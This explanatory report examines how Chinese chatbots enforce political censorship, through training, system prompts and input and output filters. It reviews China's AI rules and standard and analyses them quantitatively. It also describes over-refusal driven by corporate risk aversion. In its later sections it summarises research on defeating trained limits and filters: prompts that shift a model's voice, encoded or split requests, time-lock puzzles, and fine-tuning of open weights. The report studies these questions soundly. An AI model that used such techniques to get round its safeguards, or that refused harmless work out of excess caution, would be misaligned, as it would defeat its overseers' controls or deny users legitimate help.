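# Whether authoritarian content control can be trained into language models

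## Two places to control a chatbot: the model and the software around it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns from an enormous body of human writing. Companies build chatbots around these models, such as ChatGPT in the United States and DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot in China. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over a hundred independent experts. Some of their questions are political, and some governments want to keep the answers within political limits. China is the clearest case, because its rules for AI services require companies to keep out content that threatens state power or national unity.

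A company ordered to censor its chatbot can comply in two ways. It can train the model until it stops giving the unwanted answers, or it can leave the model roughly as it is and add software that blocks forbidden questions before they reach the model and forbidden answers before they reach the user. A company can also do both, and Yu, in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, judged in early 2024 that the models registered with the Chinese regulator probably had both. It is much less clear how much control a government can get from training alone. The model would have to voice the required positions fluently, and the training would have to keep working when users reword their questions and when someone else gets a copy of the model and starts changing it.

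### One question, from keyboard to screen

Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" That June, the Chinese army used lethal force to end weeks of student-led protest in central Beijing, and the authorities have suppressed discussion of these events ever since.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) describe in detail what can happen next. In March 2025 they asked five services (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) 80 sensitive questions, each in English and in two Chinese scripts, and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers.

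An input filter, which is software separate from the model, checks the user's question first. If the filter rejects the question, the system doesn't run a search and the model doesn't start an answer. The user gets an error message or a stock apology.

A question that passes goes to the model with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation and users normally don't see. The operator can use them to set a tone or tell the model to avoid a subject. These instructions steer the model without changing it, and the operator can rewrite them in minutes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, tentatively attribute some sudden shifts in the politics of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to system prompt edits.

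Many services can also search the web and pass the results to the model, which gives the company another place to intervene. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before any search results came back, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after the results arrived but before the answer began. The choice of results also matters because the model uses them to write its answer. Baidu-Chat returned a link to Baidu's own site 45 percent of the time.

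The model then writes its answer, and the server sends the text to the screen a piece at a time. An output filter scans the text as it appears and can cut it off or remove what has already appeared. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the network traffic contained an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a content security warning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on its best-known model, describes such a filter. After each round of conversation, software checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If there is a match, the software sends the question and answer to a second language model along with eleven written standards, one of which is that responses "should comply with relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

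### How the model came to be as it is

The model in the middle of this chain is a very large file of numbers called weights, so anyone with a copy of the file has the model. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing units, and together the weights determine how the model responds to any text. Training is the process of adjusting the weights.

Developers first choose what the model will learn from. They collect web pages and books, then remove duplicates, personal data, pornography and junk. Some filters use crude rules, such as counting the dirty words on a page, and others use a classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise unwanted text. Ball and Hackemann point out that the same tools can remove a historical event or a point of view. The text that developers keep also affects the model. Amed and Knockel (2025) warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship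 Bias in LLM* that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state.

Pre-training, by far the largest stage, comes next. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text across the whole collection. For DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, that collection came to 14.8 trillion fragments. Most of the facts a model can reproduce come from this stage. A developer who wants to change them here has to start again, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

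A pre-trained model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to answer questions and to decline some of them. Developers usually start by showing the model example questions with the answers they want. To teach it to refuse certain questions, they include examples in which the right answer is an apology. Next, human raters compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers score well with that second model. Some companies replace much of the human rating with written guidelines. In Anthropic's version, called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises draft answers using a list of principles, and the company uses the results in further training.

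The developer controls every one of these steps. It picks the examples, recruits and briefs the raters, and writes the guidelines, and the method works the same whether the forbidden subject is bomb-making or a massacre. Post-training mostly changes which answers the model gives. It does much less to remove what the model learned earlier, so a model that declines to discuss the events of 1989 may well be able to describe them. DeepSeek's researchers mention another weakness in a general discussion of the method, unrelated to politics. If the examples are narrow or biased, the model may not apply the lesson to new situations. A politically sensitive subject can come up in a history essay, a translation, a joke or a travel plan, and no set of examples covers every case.

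Ball and Hackemann rank the stages by how deep the change goes. They call a change to the pre-training data "fundamental", a change in post-training "persistent" and a control applied while the model runs "superficial". Changing the pre-training data also costs the most, and controlling the model while it runs costs the least.

### Four replies to the same question

A censor might be content with any of four results. The replies quoted here are invented, and all of them answer the Tiananmen question.

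An ignorant model would answer, "Tiananmen Square is a large public square in central Beijing. I am not aware of any notable event there in 1989." To get this answer, the developer has to keep all mention of the event out of the training text. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable material at the scale of modern training. Even if a developer managed it, a web search could still supply the missing information.

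A refusal is a reply that openly declines to answer, such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that question." Refusals are easy to train into the model or add through the software around it. Users can also tell from a refusal that there is something to look for.

A chatbot deflects when it withholds help without saying so, for example by replying, "Modern Chinese history is a rich subject. For accurate information, please consult official publications." *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats deflection as a separate form of non-compliance, because a researcher who searches replies for apologies will miss it.

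The most ambitious kind of answer gives the official line. Asked about 1989, a chatbot might say: "In 1989 a political disturbance took place in Beijing. The government took decisive measures, which restored order and secured the stability on which China's later development rests." This is fluent and seems responsive, so a user who knows nothing about the subject has no reason to suspect anything. Ablove and colleagues found a real case when they asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, was dismissed. One reply described a normal rotation of officials and praised his contribution to diplomacy. The other four reported the dismissal and the rumours of an affair, so Qwen did not give the official line consistently.

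Software outside the model can refuse a question, deflect it with a canned reply such as Baidu-Chat's suggestion to talk about a different topic, or paste in a prepared statement. Only the model can compose an answer that follows the official line when nobody anticipated the question. Its training, its system prompt or the search results it receives can steer it to do so. A government that wants a chatbot to persuade users as well as withhold information therefore has to consider how the model produces its answers.

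Researchers define these categories differently. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship (refusals and off-topic replies) from soft censorship (answers that silently omit important elements). *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers only explicit refusals, leaving out omission and historical revisionism. That is a reasonable way to keep a study manageable, but it means a model that repeats the official version can have as low a refusal count as one that answers freely.

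### Why the location matters

An external filter applies to one service. Its operator can update it within hours, which is useful when a minister disappears and his name becomes sensitive overnight. Changing a trained-in restriction requires further training, which can disturb the model's other behaviour. But as Liu and colleagues observe, a restriction in the weights is carried into every copy of the model and whatever other developers build on it, including in countries where the original government has no authority.

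How much the distinction between the model and the software around it matters depends on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users reach the model only through the company's website, app or programming interface, so the company can add any software controls it wants. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run them without the developer's input filter, output filter or system prompt. Any restrictions that remain must come from training. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers offer both a hosted service and published weights.

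Publishing the model also gives it to people who may want to undo the training. They can fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples they choose. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this could compromise the protections in a public model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall open weights after release. A state that relies on training therefore gains wide reach but loses control over the copies.

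Comparing a chatbot's answers on its website with those of a downloaded copy isolates the effect of the website's filter only if both use the same weights, and companies do not always reveal which version their website runs. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) made a similar comparison with DeepSeek-R1. A small version on a laptop gave information about the Tiananmen Square massacre and, unlike the online service, about Xi Jinping, though it did not readily answer a question about whether he had done anything bad. But the small version was a different model. DeepSeek had made it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case a Qwen or a Llama (Meta's open model). The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of changing the model.

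### Telling a refusal from a block

To a user, a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look the same. Doubao's filter displays "Sorry, I can't answer your question", and the model's own refusals sometimes begin "I can't answer this question". DeepSeek's input block appears as a plain reply, with no warning. Liu and colleagues note that chatbot refusals are also harder to study than deleted social media posts, which researchers can find and count, because only the person who asked sees the refusal.

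The operator can tell which layer refused a prompt by logging each layer or switching one off. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev on non-political questions. The filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused another three. A user would have seen 27 refusals, with no way to tell which came from the filter and which from the model. DeepSeek's researchers ran their own 1,120 safety questions on R1 with and without the external system. The rejection rate was 5.6 percent without it and 27.3 percent with it, although the model's weights were the same in both runs. Someone who had tested only the website would have badly overestimated how often the model itself refuses.

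Outsiders have to infer whether a refusal came from the model or the software around it, and the easiest evidence to get is the wording. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and refusals repeated word for word come from external guardrails, and that the rest come from fine-tuning, since a model chooses its words with some randomness. This assumption is sensible but can be wrong. Ablove and colleagues found no sign of a block in the traffic for a number of refusals, which they attribute to the models, yet these were also repeated word for word, including one DeepSeek apology that appeared 36 times.

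Network traffic is better evidence of a software filter. A block can leave an error code, a stream that breaks off, or an answer that reached the browser but was never displayed. But a filter that runs entirely on the server and sends back a normal-looking apology might leave no trace in the traffic.

Other methods start from the questions. *R1dacted* (2025) compares one model with several others to find "local censorship", meaning refusals that the others don't share. This helps separate a company's own policy from caution common across the industry. Experimenters can also change one feature of a request, such as the country it concerns, while keeping the rest fixed. This shows what triggers a restriction, but Liu and colleagues, who use the method, say it cannot separate the model's restrictions from those of the software around it.

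When a model's weights are published, researchers can run it without the surrounding software and see which refusals remain. They can also look inside the model. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) looks for restrictions that developers put in during training by searching for patterns in the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. If strengthening or weakening a pattern changes whether the model refuses, the restriction is in the model. Neither method shows that anyone intended the restriction, because the model may have picked it up from censored text. Noels and colleagues concede that intent is often impossible to establish from outside.

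## What Chinese rules demand and how developers say they comply

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Seven central government departments issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The rules apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A university that builds a model for its own research is exempt, as is a company that never opens its model to the mainland public.

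Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal values. It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The article names no events or people, so a company must decide for itself whether an accurate account of June 1989 harms the nation's image.

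Under the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, services "must not generate" such content, but the unofficial English translation omits the verb "generate". On a literal reading, a company breaks the rule as soon as its model writes a forbidden answer, even if a filter removes it before anyone reads it. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, report it to the authorities and correct the problem with measures such as retraining the model ("model optimization training").

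The government softened the Measures before it issued them. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, an April 2023 draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and a government safety review for every model. The final text drops that fine and often requires "effective measures" instead of guaranteed results. The ban in Article 4 is still absolute, and regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections.

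A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A general-purpose chatbot almost certainly counts as such a service. Yu counted 40 models and applications that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had approved by early 2024, including 14 that January. The Measures do not specify what the assessment involves.

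### The national standard

The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

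SAMR classes the standard as recommended, so it isn't binding in the way the Measures are. But its introduction states that it supports registration, testing and evaluation, which gives companies seeking approval a strong reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). In an introductory note, CSET says it is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given cutthroat competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, but attributes this to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

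The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of core socialist values and follow Article 4 closely. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest range from copyright infringement to unreliable medical information. The main numerical requirements are these:

| Requirement | Threshold | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content in a sample from any one data source | At most 5% | Training data |
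| Filtered training data, human check of at least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Training data |
| Filtered training data, automated check of at least a tenth of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Training data |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable | Model |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Model |
| At least 300 questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused | Model |
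| Keyword list, updated weekly | At least 10,000 entries | Data checks and filters |

Only the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in the main text. The other numbers come from an appendix that the drafters marked "for reference".

Control starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a web domain or a published dataset, a company must check a random sample, and it must not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collection and then filter everything that remains. It must also combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. Data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan counts as foreign here.

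These limits wouldn't keep a model ignorant of the filtered subjects, because the automated check still allows up to 2 percent of items to be bad after filtering. In a collection the size of DeepSeek-V3's, that is almost 300 billion fragments of text, if the bad items are about as long as the others. A decent account of the events of 1989 needs a few thousand. A companion standard, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the data in more detail. CSET observes in a note to its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

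Annotators, who write or label the examples used in post-training, must be trained in the relevant law and pass a test before they start. A second person must approve every safety example. The company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of success during training, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples as one way to improve it. Assessors then check the training records for evidence of this kind of work.

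### Which clauses reach the model itself

The 90 percent test measures model-generated content, which a note in the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by relying on an output filter and has to change the model's behaviour. It could presumably do this with the help of a system prompt, which the definition doesn't rule out.

The standard also requires every service to screen what users type, using keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and to suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Each service must have staff to monitor it and keep up with changes in national policy. The standard explicitly requires a keyword check on answers only when the model runs on the user's own device, such as a phone. The device must then carry its own filter and update the keyword list whenever it goes online. Ablove and colleagues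 found that hosted services filter their answers anyway.

The company has to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, with at least 20 on each of a list of subjects that includes China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every political question, or even just every question that mentioned Chinese history, would fail. The company has to train the model to discuss these subjects without producing anything forbidden, which is much harder than training it to refuse.

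This still doesn't amount to a demand for answers that follow the official line. The closest the standard comes is a clause directing companies to bring answers nearer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a vague deflection might count as an answer. A developer could pass the refusal test with a model that is evasive about the Party and never praises it.

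If a company publishes weights trained to pass the 90 percent test, neither the Measures nor the standard requires foreign users to keep the restrictions. China may soon control the export of some weights for other reasons. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a proposal covering the largest and most capable models. The Commerce Ministry justifies the proposal by citing the risk of attacks on infrastructure and government systems. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

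### What a 90 percent pass rate allows

Suppose a company prepares the minimum of 2,000 test questions. An assessor draws 1,000 at random and reads the model's answers. The model can give 100 forbidden answers and still pass. An answer that calls for the overthrow of the state counts the same as one that reveals a trade secret.

The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, which include subversion. If the company writes exactly 50 on subversion, about 25 will appear in the 1,000-question sample. A model that gave a subversive answer to all 25 would use up a quarter of the failures it is allowed. One neighbouring category covers national security and the national image, and another covers separatism and social stability. If the company writes 50 questions for each of the three categories, about 75 will appear in the sample. A model could fail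 all 75, answer everything else acceptably and pass with 92.5 percent.

The refusal test is harder. The assessor draws 300 questions from a list the model should refuse, and the model can answer no more than 15. If the list has the minimum 500 questions and only the minimum 20 on subversion, the draw will include about 12 of those 20. A model that answered all of them and refused everything else would usually pass. If it also answered every question in the other two political categories, it would answer about 36 and almost certainly fail.

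The overall score is a poor guide to how well a model keeps to political limits, because two models that both score 92 percent could behave completely differently on political questions. The CAC is still unlikely to approve a chatbot that advocates revolution in 25 consecutive answers. Companies can write more political questions than the minimum, and regulators can ask their own.

A high score may also partly reflect practice on the test questions. The standard recommends that companies build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again, but it doesn't require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment.

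The drafters, who included engineers from companies that train these models, set a pass rate that lets one answer in ten fail. The simplest explanation is that they didn't expect training to work every time, though they may instead have wanted to make compliance easier for smaller companies. Article 4 makes no exception for those failures, so a company that wants to comply with both documents needs filters to catch them.

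### How companies go about it

Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from journalists and the companies' own papers. Ball and Hackemann, citing a 2024 Financial Times article by McMorrow and Hu, write that Chinese AI companies start by removing problematic information from their training data and then build a database of keywords that violate core socialist values.

According to another 2024 press report, by Lin, which Ball and Hackemann also cite, the CAC requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model must decline, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

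These numbers are at least ten times the minimums in the standard, which are 2,000 test questions and 500 to refuse. Both sets of figures can be right, because a company can exceed a minimum and Lin was writing before SAMR issued the standard. But neither the Measures nor the standard contains the larger figures, so the only support for them is press reporting. If Lin is right that half the questions are political, the refusal test is more demanding than the minimums imply. About 150 of the 300 sampled questions would be political, and a model that answered more than 15 of them would fail.

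Yu, citing DeepSeek's technical paper, reports that the company collected safety examples on "various sensitive topics" and set up a group of twenty people to write test cases. The group varied the wording of each question so that users couldn't easily trick the model by rephrasing, which is a sensible response to the weakness of training on narrow examples. Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company, focused on filtering instead and showed off its keyword filter at the launch of its own model in June 2023.

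All of this measures effort, not whether the controls work. A company could write 70,000 test questions and still release a model that produces prohibited content when a user rewords one of them. A rule requiring a 95 percent refusal rate also doesn't show that any model achieves it.

The state also supplies training data. Ball and Hackemann, again citing Lin, report that People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that reflects what Party leaders consider safe for training models. If a developer uses such a corpus, the text should pass the data checks easily, and more of the model's training text gives the official account of events. It is unknown how much of any leading model's training text comes from this corpus.

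The Measures encourage this kind of project, since Article 6 calls for public platforms for training data. Work seems to have continued: *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026) links to Cowhig's own post on version 4.0 of a "Chinese Internet Basic Corpus", which he describes as a way of keeping training data "ideologically pure". A clean corpus would also be useful to a developer who only wanted better Chinese text.

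Lin reported that in May 2024 the CAC revealed plans for its own chatbot, which would follow political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy. Such a chatbot would have to give the official line, which is more than the national standard requires of commercial chatbots.

### Other countries

There is much less evidence for countries other than China. Ball and Hackemann list Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran among the countries with reported state intervention in language models, or attempts to build models that fit the government's political agenda. They rely on a 2025 report by Vesteinsson and colleagues and cite no law from any of the five. The reports may well be accurate, since a government can pressure a company in private or pay for a model that supports its agenda without passing a law. But they don't establish that Russia, Vietnam or Iran has a legal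 ban like Article 4 or a required pass rate for models.

Ball and Hackemann also point to the United States, where, according to news reports, the Trump administration has pressed technology companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. This is political pressure on what a model says, but it falls far short of a registration system with lists of questions that the model must refuse.

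## Arguments for and against training political limits into a model

### The methods work for any set of values

Developers use alignment methods to bring a model's behaviour into line with human intentions and values. The same methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square. Ball and Hackemann, who count themselves among alignment researchers, argue that nothing in the methods guarantees that the intentions are good. If they are right, every advance that makes models follow their developers' wishes more reliably also gives a better tool to any government that controls the developers.

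They rate the three places where a developer can intervene:

| | Filtering the training data | Post-training | Control while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training pipeline | The weights | The running service |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
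| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Post-training is a compromise between cost and how deeply the limits are built into the model. Changing those limits is also getting cheaper, because a company that trains from written guidelines can rewrite them instead of collecting new ratings from people.

Ball and Hackemann call a restriction misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. They worry about companies as well as states. They also worry that restrictions will spread, because a company that sells in many countries may find it too expensive to tune a separate model for each one, and may apply the strictest government's rules to everybody.

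Some of their own evidence suggests that this kind of control is still imprecise. After Grok was instructed to be more "politically incorrect", it also produced antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. That instruction was a change to the system prompt, so it doesn't prove that training would go wrong in the same way. But a censor who tries to change a model's politics in one particular way may well change them in other ways too.

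Their remedies start with disclosure. Developers should show their alignment policies and data to independent auditors at least, and researchers should build tests for suppressed information that work without the developer's help and cover more countries than China. Ball and Hackemann also want a competitive market, so that users can choose between models with different slants, and public education about censorship and manipulation by chatbots. Researchers should be more honest about how others could misuse their work. (The guidelines of the conference that accepted their paper let many authors get by with a stock sentence on social impact.)

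These proposals are sensible for a democracy, but they do much less for someone in a country where the state wants the censorship, which Ball and Hackemann admit is an open problem. A user in China can't switch to a Western chatbot because none are available there.

Ball and Hackemann also answer critics on both sides. A libertarian might argue that alignment research should stop because adults can decide for themselves what to read, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every Word document. On this view, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) help safeguard freedom, much like the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get past internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reply that press reports already link badly aligned chatbots to suicides, and that the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision.

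Other critics think the risk is exaggerated because governments can ban models they dislike and democracies have laws against manipulation. Ball and Hackemann point out that these laws only help where courts enforce them. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but it might protect a company that chose to slant one. The argument about bans is also weak, because a government that bans foreign chatbots still has to decide what domestic ones may say.

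A better objection is that the argument rests on the assumption that all values are equally easy to teach. A method that works well for teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes may be a poor way to teach it political loyalty.

### Political limits are hard to write down

Post-training requires specific examples, but Chinese law supplies only categories, such as harm to the nation's image, and almost any subject can fall into one of them. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) mentions the health of the economy, the war in Ukraine and the definition of "democracy". One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models can't count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 suggests 1989. If Chinese censors care more about calls to organise than about complaints, as some researchers believe, the model may also have to distinguish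 between the two.

The best reply is that people often learn vague rules from cases. Newspaper editors in Beijing have no complete list of forbidden sentences, yet most stay out of trouble. Language models are good at learning such patterns, and a company can give a model thousands of examples. Like the editors, the model will still make mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

A model trained to follow political limits can also become outdated when those limits change. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example. After a clip of Xi Jinping talking about living to 150 spread abroad, discussion of "150 years old" spiked on Chinese platforms, and then the authorities suppressed it. The article also reports that one WeChat user's joke to a colleague about immortality never arrived. A model that finished training a week earlier would not have learned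 that the number 150 was sensitive. Huan Li, who created software for building chatbots, told Vice that companies could fine-tune a model on approved content or add a layer of censorship to its output. Vice reports that this is tricky because the guidelines are "ambiguous and mercurial".

Changing political limits give a company a good reason not to rely on training alone, but it can still use training for long-standing limits, which account for most of what the Chinese government censors. The events of 1989, for example, have been off limits for more than thirty years, so a company can safely train a model to avoid them. It can use a keyword filter and the system prompt for topics that have just become sensitive.

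Developers also have more to lose when a chatbot gives a politically forbidden answer than when it refuses a harmless question, such as one about the Ming dynasty. ChatYuan, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, lasted six days after its launch in February 2023, according to Global Voices. That October, people complained online that a device made by iFlytek had written an essay attacking Mao Zedong, and the company's share price dropped, as Marianne Lu recounts in the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*.

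If a forbidden answer harms a company 1,000 times as much as a needless refusal, the company is better off refusing whenever the chance of a forbidden answer is above about one in 1,000. This can mean refusing nearly 1,000 harmless questions for each one it needed to stop. Toner, Xiao and Ding expected this kind of caution because the available methods worked "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". Some users told them that XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot spun out of Microsoft, had become less functional over time.

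The national standard limits needless refusals, which gives companies a reason to be more precise about what their models refuse. But each company writes its own test questions and can presumably choose ones its model handles well.

Finally, a model has to learn something about a forbidden subject to avoid it. If a user asked about "the spring when the students filled the square", a model trained on nothing about 1989 wouldn't recognize a reason to refuse, and might even help the user improve an essay on the subject. The less a censor lets a model learn about a subject, the harder it is to train the model to avoid it. But a model that has learned the forbidden material could reveal it if that training fails.

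### Training makes a behaviour rare without removing it

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that under certain assumptions a limit trained into a model doesn't hold. They treat the model as a mixture of two components, or ways of continuing a text. One behaves as the developer wants, and the other doesn't. For a Chinese developer, these might be an official voice and a frank voice. Training gives the frank voice a very small weight, which they call α, but leaves it above zero.

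A prompt changes the balance, because the model continues a text in the voice that best fits what it has read so far. The rule is the ordinary one for updating odds:

odds of the frank voice after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × (probability of the prompt in the frank voice / probability of the prompt in the official voice)

Suppose training has reduced the odds of a model writing in the frank voice rather than the official one to 1:1,000. A user then writes an opening in the style of a dissident historian, and the frank voice is twice as likely as the official one to produce each sentence, so each sentence doubles the odds. Ten sentences multiply the odds by 1,024, making them about even. After seventeen, they are about 131:1, and the model will almost certainly continue in the frank voice.

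Now suppose the developer trains the model much harder and makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, reducing the odds to one in a million. The user needs only ten more sentences to elicit it.

In the theorem, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

β measures how strongly an average sentence favours the unwanted component, and ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's behaviour and that component's. The logs are natural, so a doubling with each sentence corresponds to a β of about 0.69. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives about fifteen sentences for the 1-to-1,000 example.

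Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. A protective system prompt increases the amount of text a user needs to guarantee success, but only in proportion to the system prompt's length. The operator can also generate many answers and show only the best behaved. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that this method comes close to the best possible trade-off between better-scoring answers and departure from the original model. Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, the user in the example still needs only about ten more sentences when the operator chooses the best of 1,000 answers.

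"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" also tests the idea on Meta's Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so the paper fine-tunes a copy to behave badly and uses that copy's writing as the prompt. For "agreeableness", about three sentences were enough to make the original model behave the same way, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimate of β, which measures how distinct the unwanted behaviour is, was five times higher for the model with safety training than for the one without it. This hints that training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to pick out, though the paper leaves this as a conjecture.

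The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If α is zero, no prompt can bring the behaviour back, so the theorem doesn't help a user whose model never learned about an event. The unwanted component also has to stay unwanted whatever the user types, and each new sentence has to raise its odds by enough. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the first sentence doubles them, and each later sentence multiplies them by the square root of the previous factor. The odds then never exceed 4 to 1,000, however long the prompt.

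The theory also assumes that every sentence has a true score for good or bad behaviour, which is a strange assumption about political speech. It applies to a model with fixed weights and no other protection, but an operator can limit the length of prompts or put a filter around the model.

### Filters have limits of their own

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines how well such a filter could possibly work. It distinguishes rules about form, such as a list of banned words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on explaining tax fraud. A computer can easily check a text against a list, but most political rules are about meaning.

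Their main result assumes that the model can put its answer into a code the user chooses, such as moving every letter three places along the alphabet, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. Any harmless-looking text could then be a coded version of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer can't determine which code the user chose, so to be consistent it has to allow everything or block everything.

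For computer programs, they also use Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves acceptably. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

A user can also get forbidden material in harmless pieces. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for the parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and then puts them together. Even if a filter allows only two possible answers, the user can treat one as a 0 and the other as a 1, and extract a forbidden text one digit at a time.

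In practice, models make mistakes when they encode text, and users who split a forbidden request into permitted parts have to know how to combine the answers. The proof that a filter cannot catch encoded text does not apply to one that reads the question as well as the answer, but splitting a request can still get past it. An operator can also allow only approved questions and answers, but the model then does no more than a lookup table, at greater expense. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating censorship as a security problem and using measures such as access controls and monitoring. China already does some of this, since its national standard says services should suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

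Filters that screen users' questions face a similar problem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that takes a known amount of computation to open. They show that someone could build a model that solves the puzzle and follows the request, while any much faster filter detects nothing unusual. They admit that this model is contrived. But a company wants its filter to use less computation than its model, and a filter as capable as the model would need political training of its own.

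Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, so the model itself needs good judgment. Wolf and colleagues instead recommend focusing on methods that control the model while it runs. Neither approach guarantees a censor control over the model's output. But all of these proofs concern people who are trying to get around the controls, which most users don't do.

### Censorship can leak and still work

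Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, argues in *Censored* (2018) that Chinese internet censorship works largely through friction. Anyone with enough time and determination can get around it, but most people don't want political information badly enough to bother. A slow page or a missing search result is enough to send them elsewhere. This also separates the few who get around the censorship from the wider public they might influence.

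On this view, a chatbot that refuses 95 percent of questions about 1989 is an effective censorship tool, because users who get a refusal will usually go back to whatever they were doing. An answer that follows the official line serves the censor even better.

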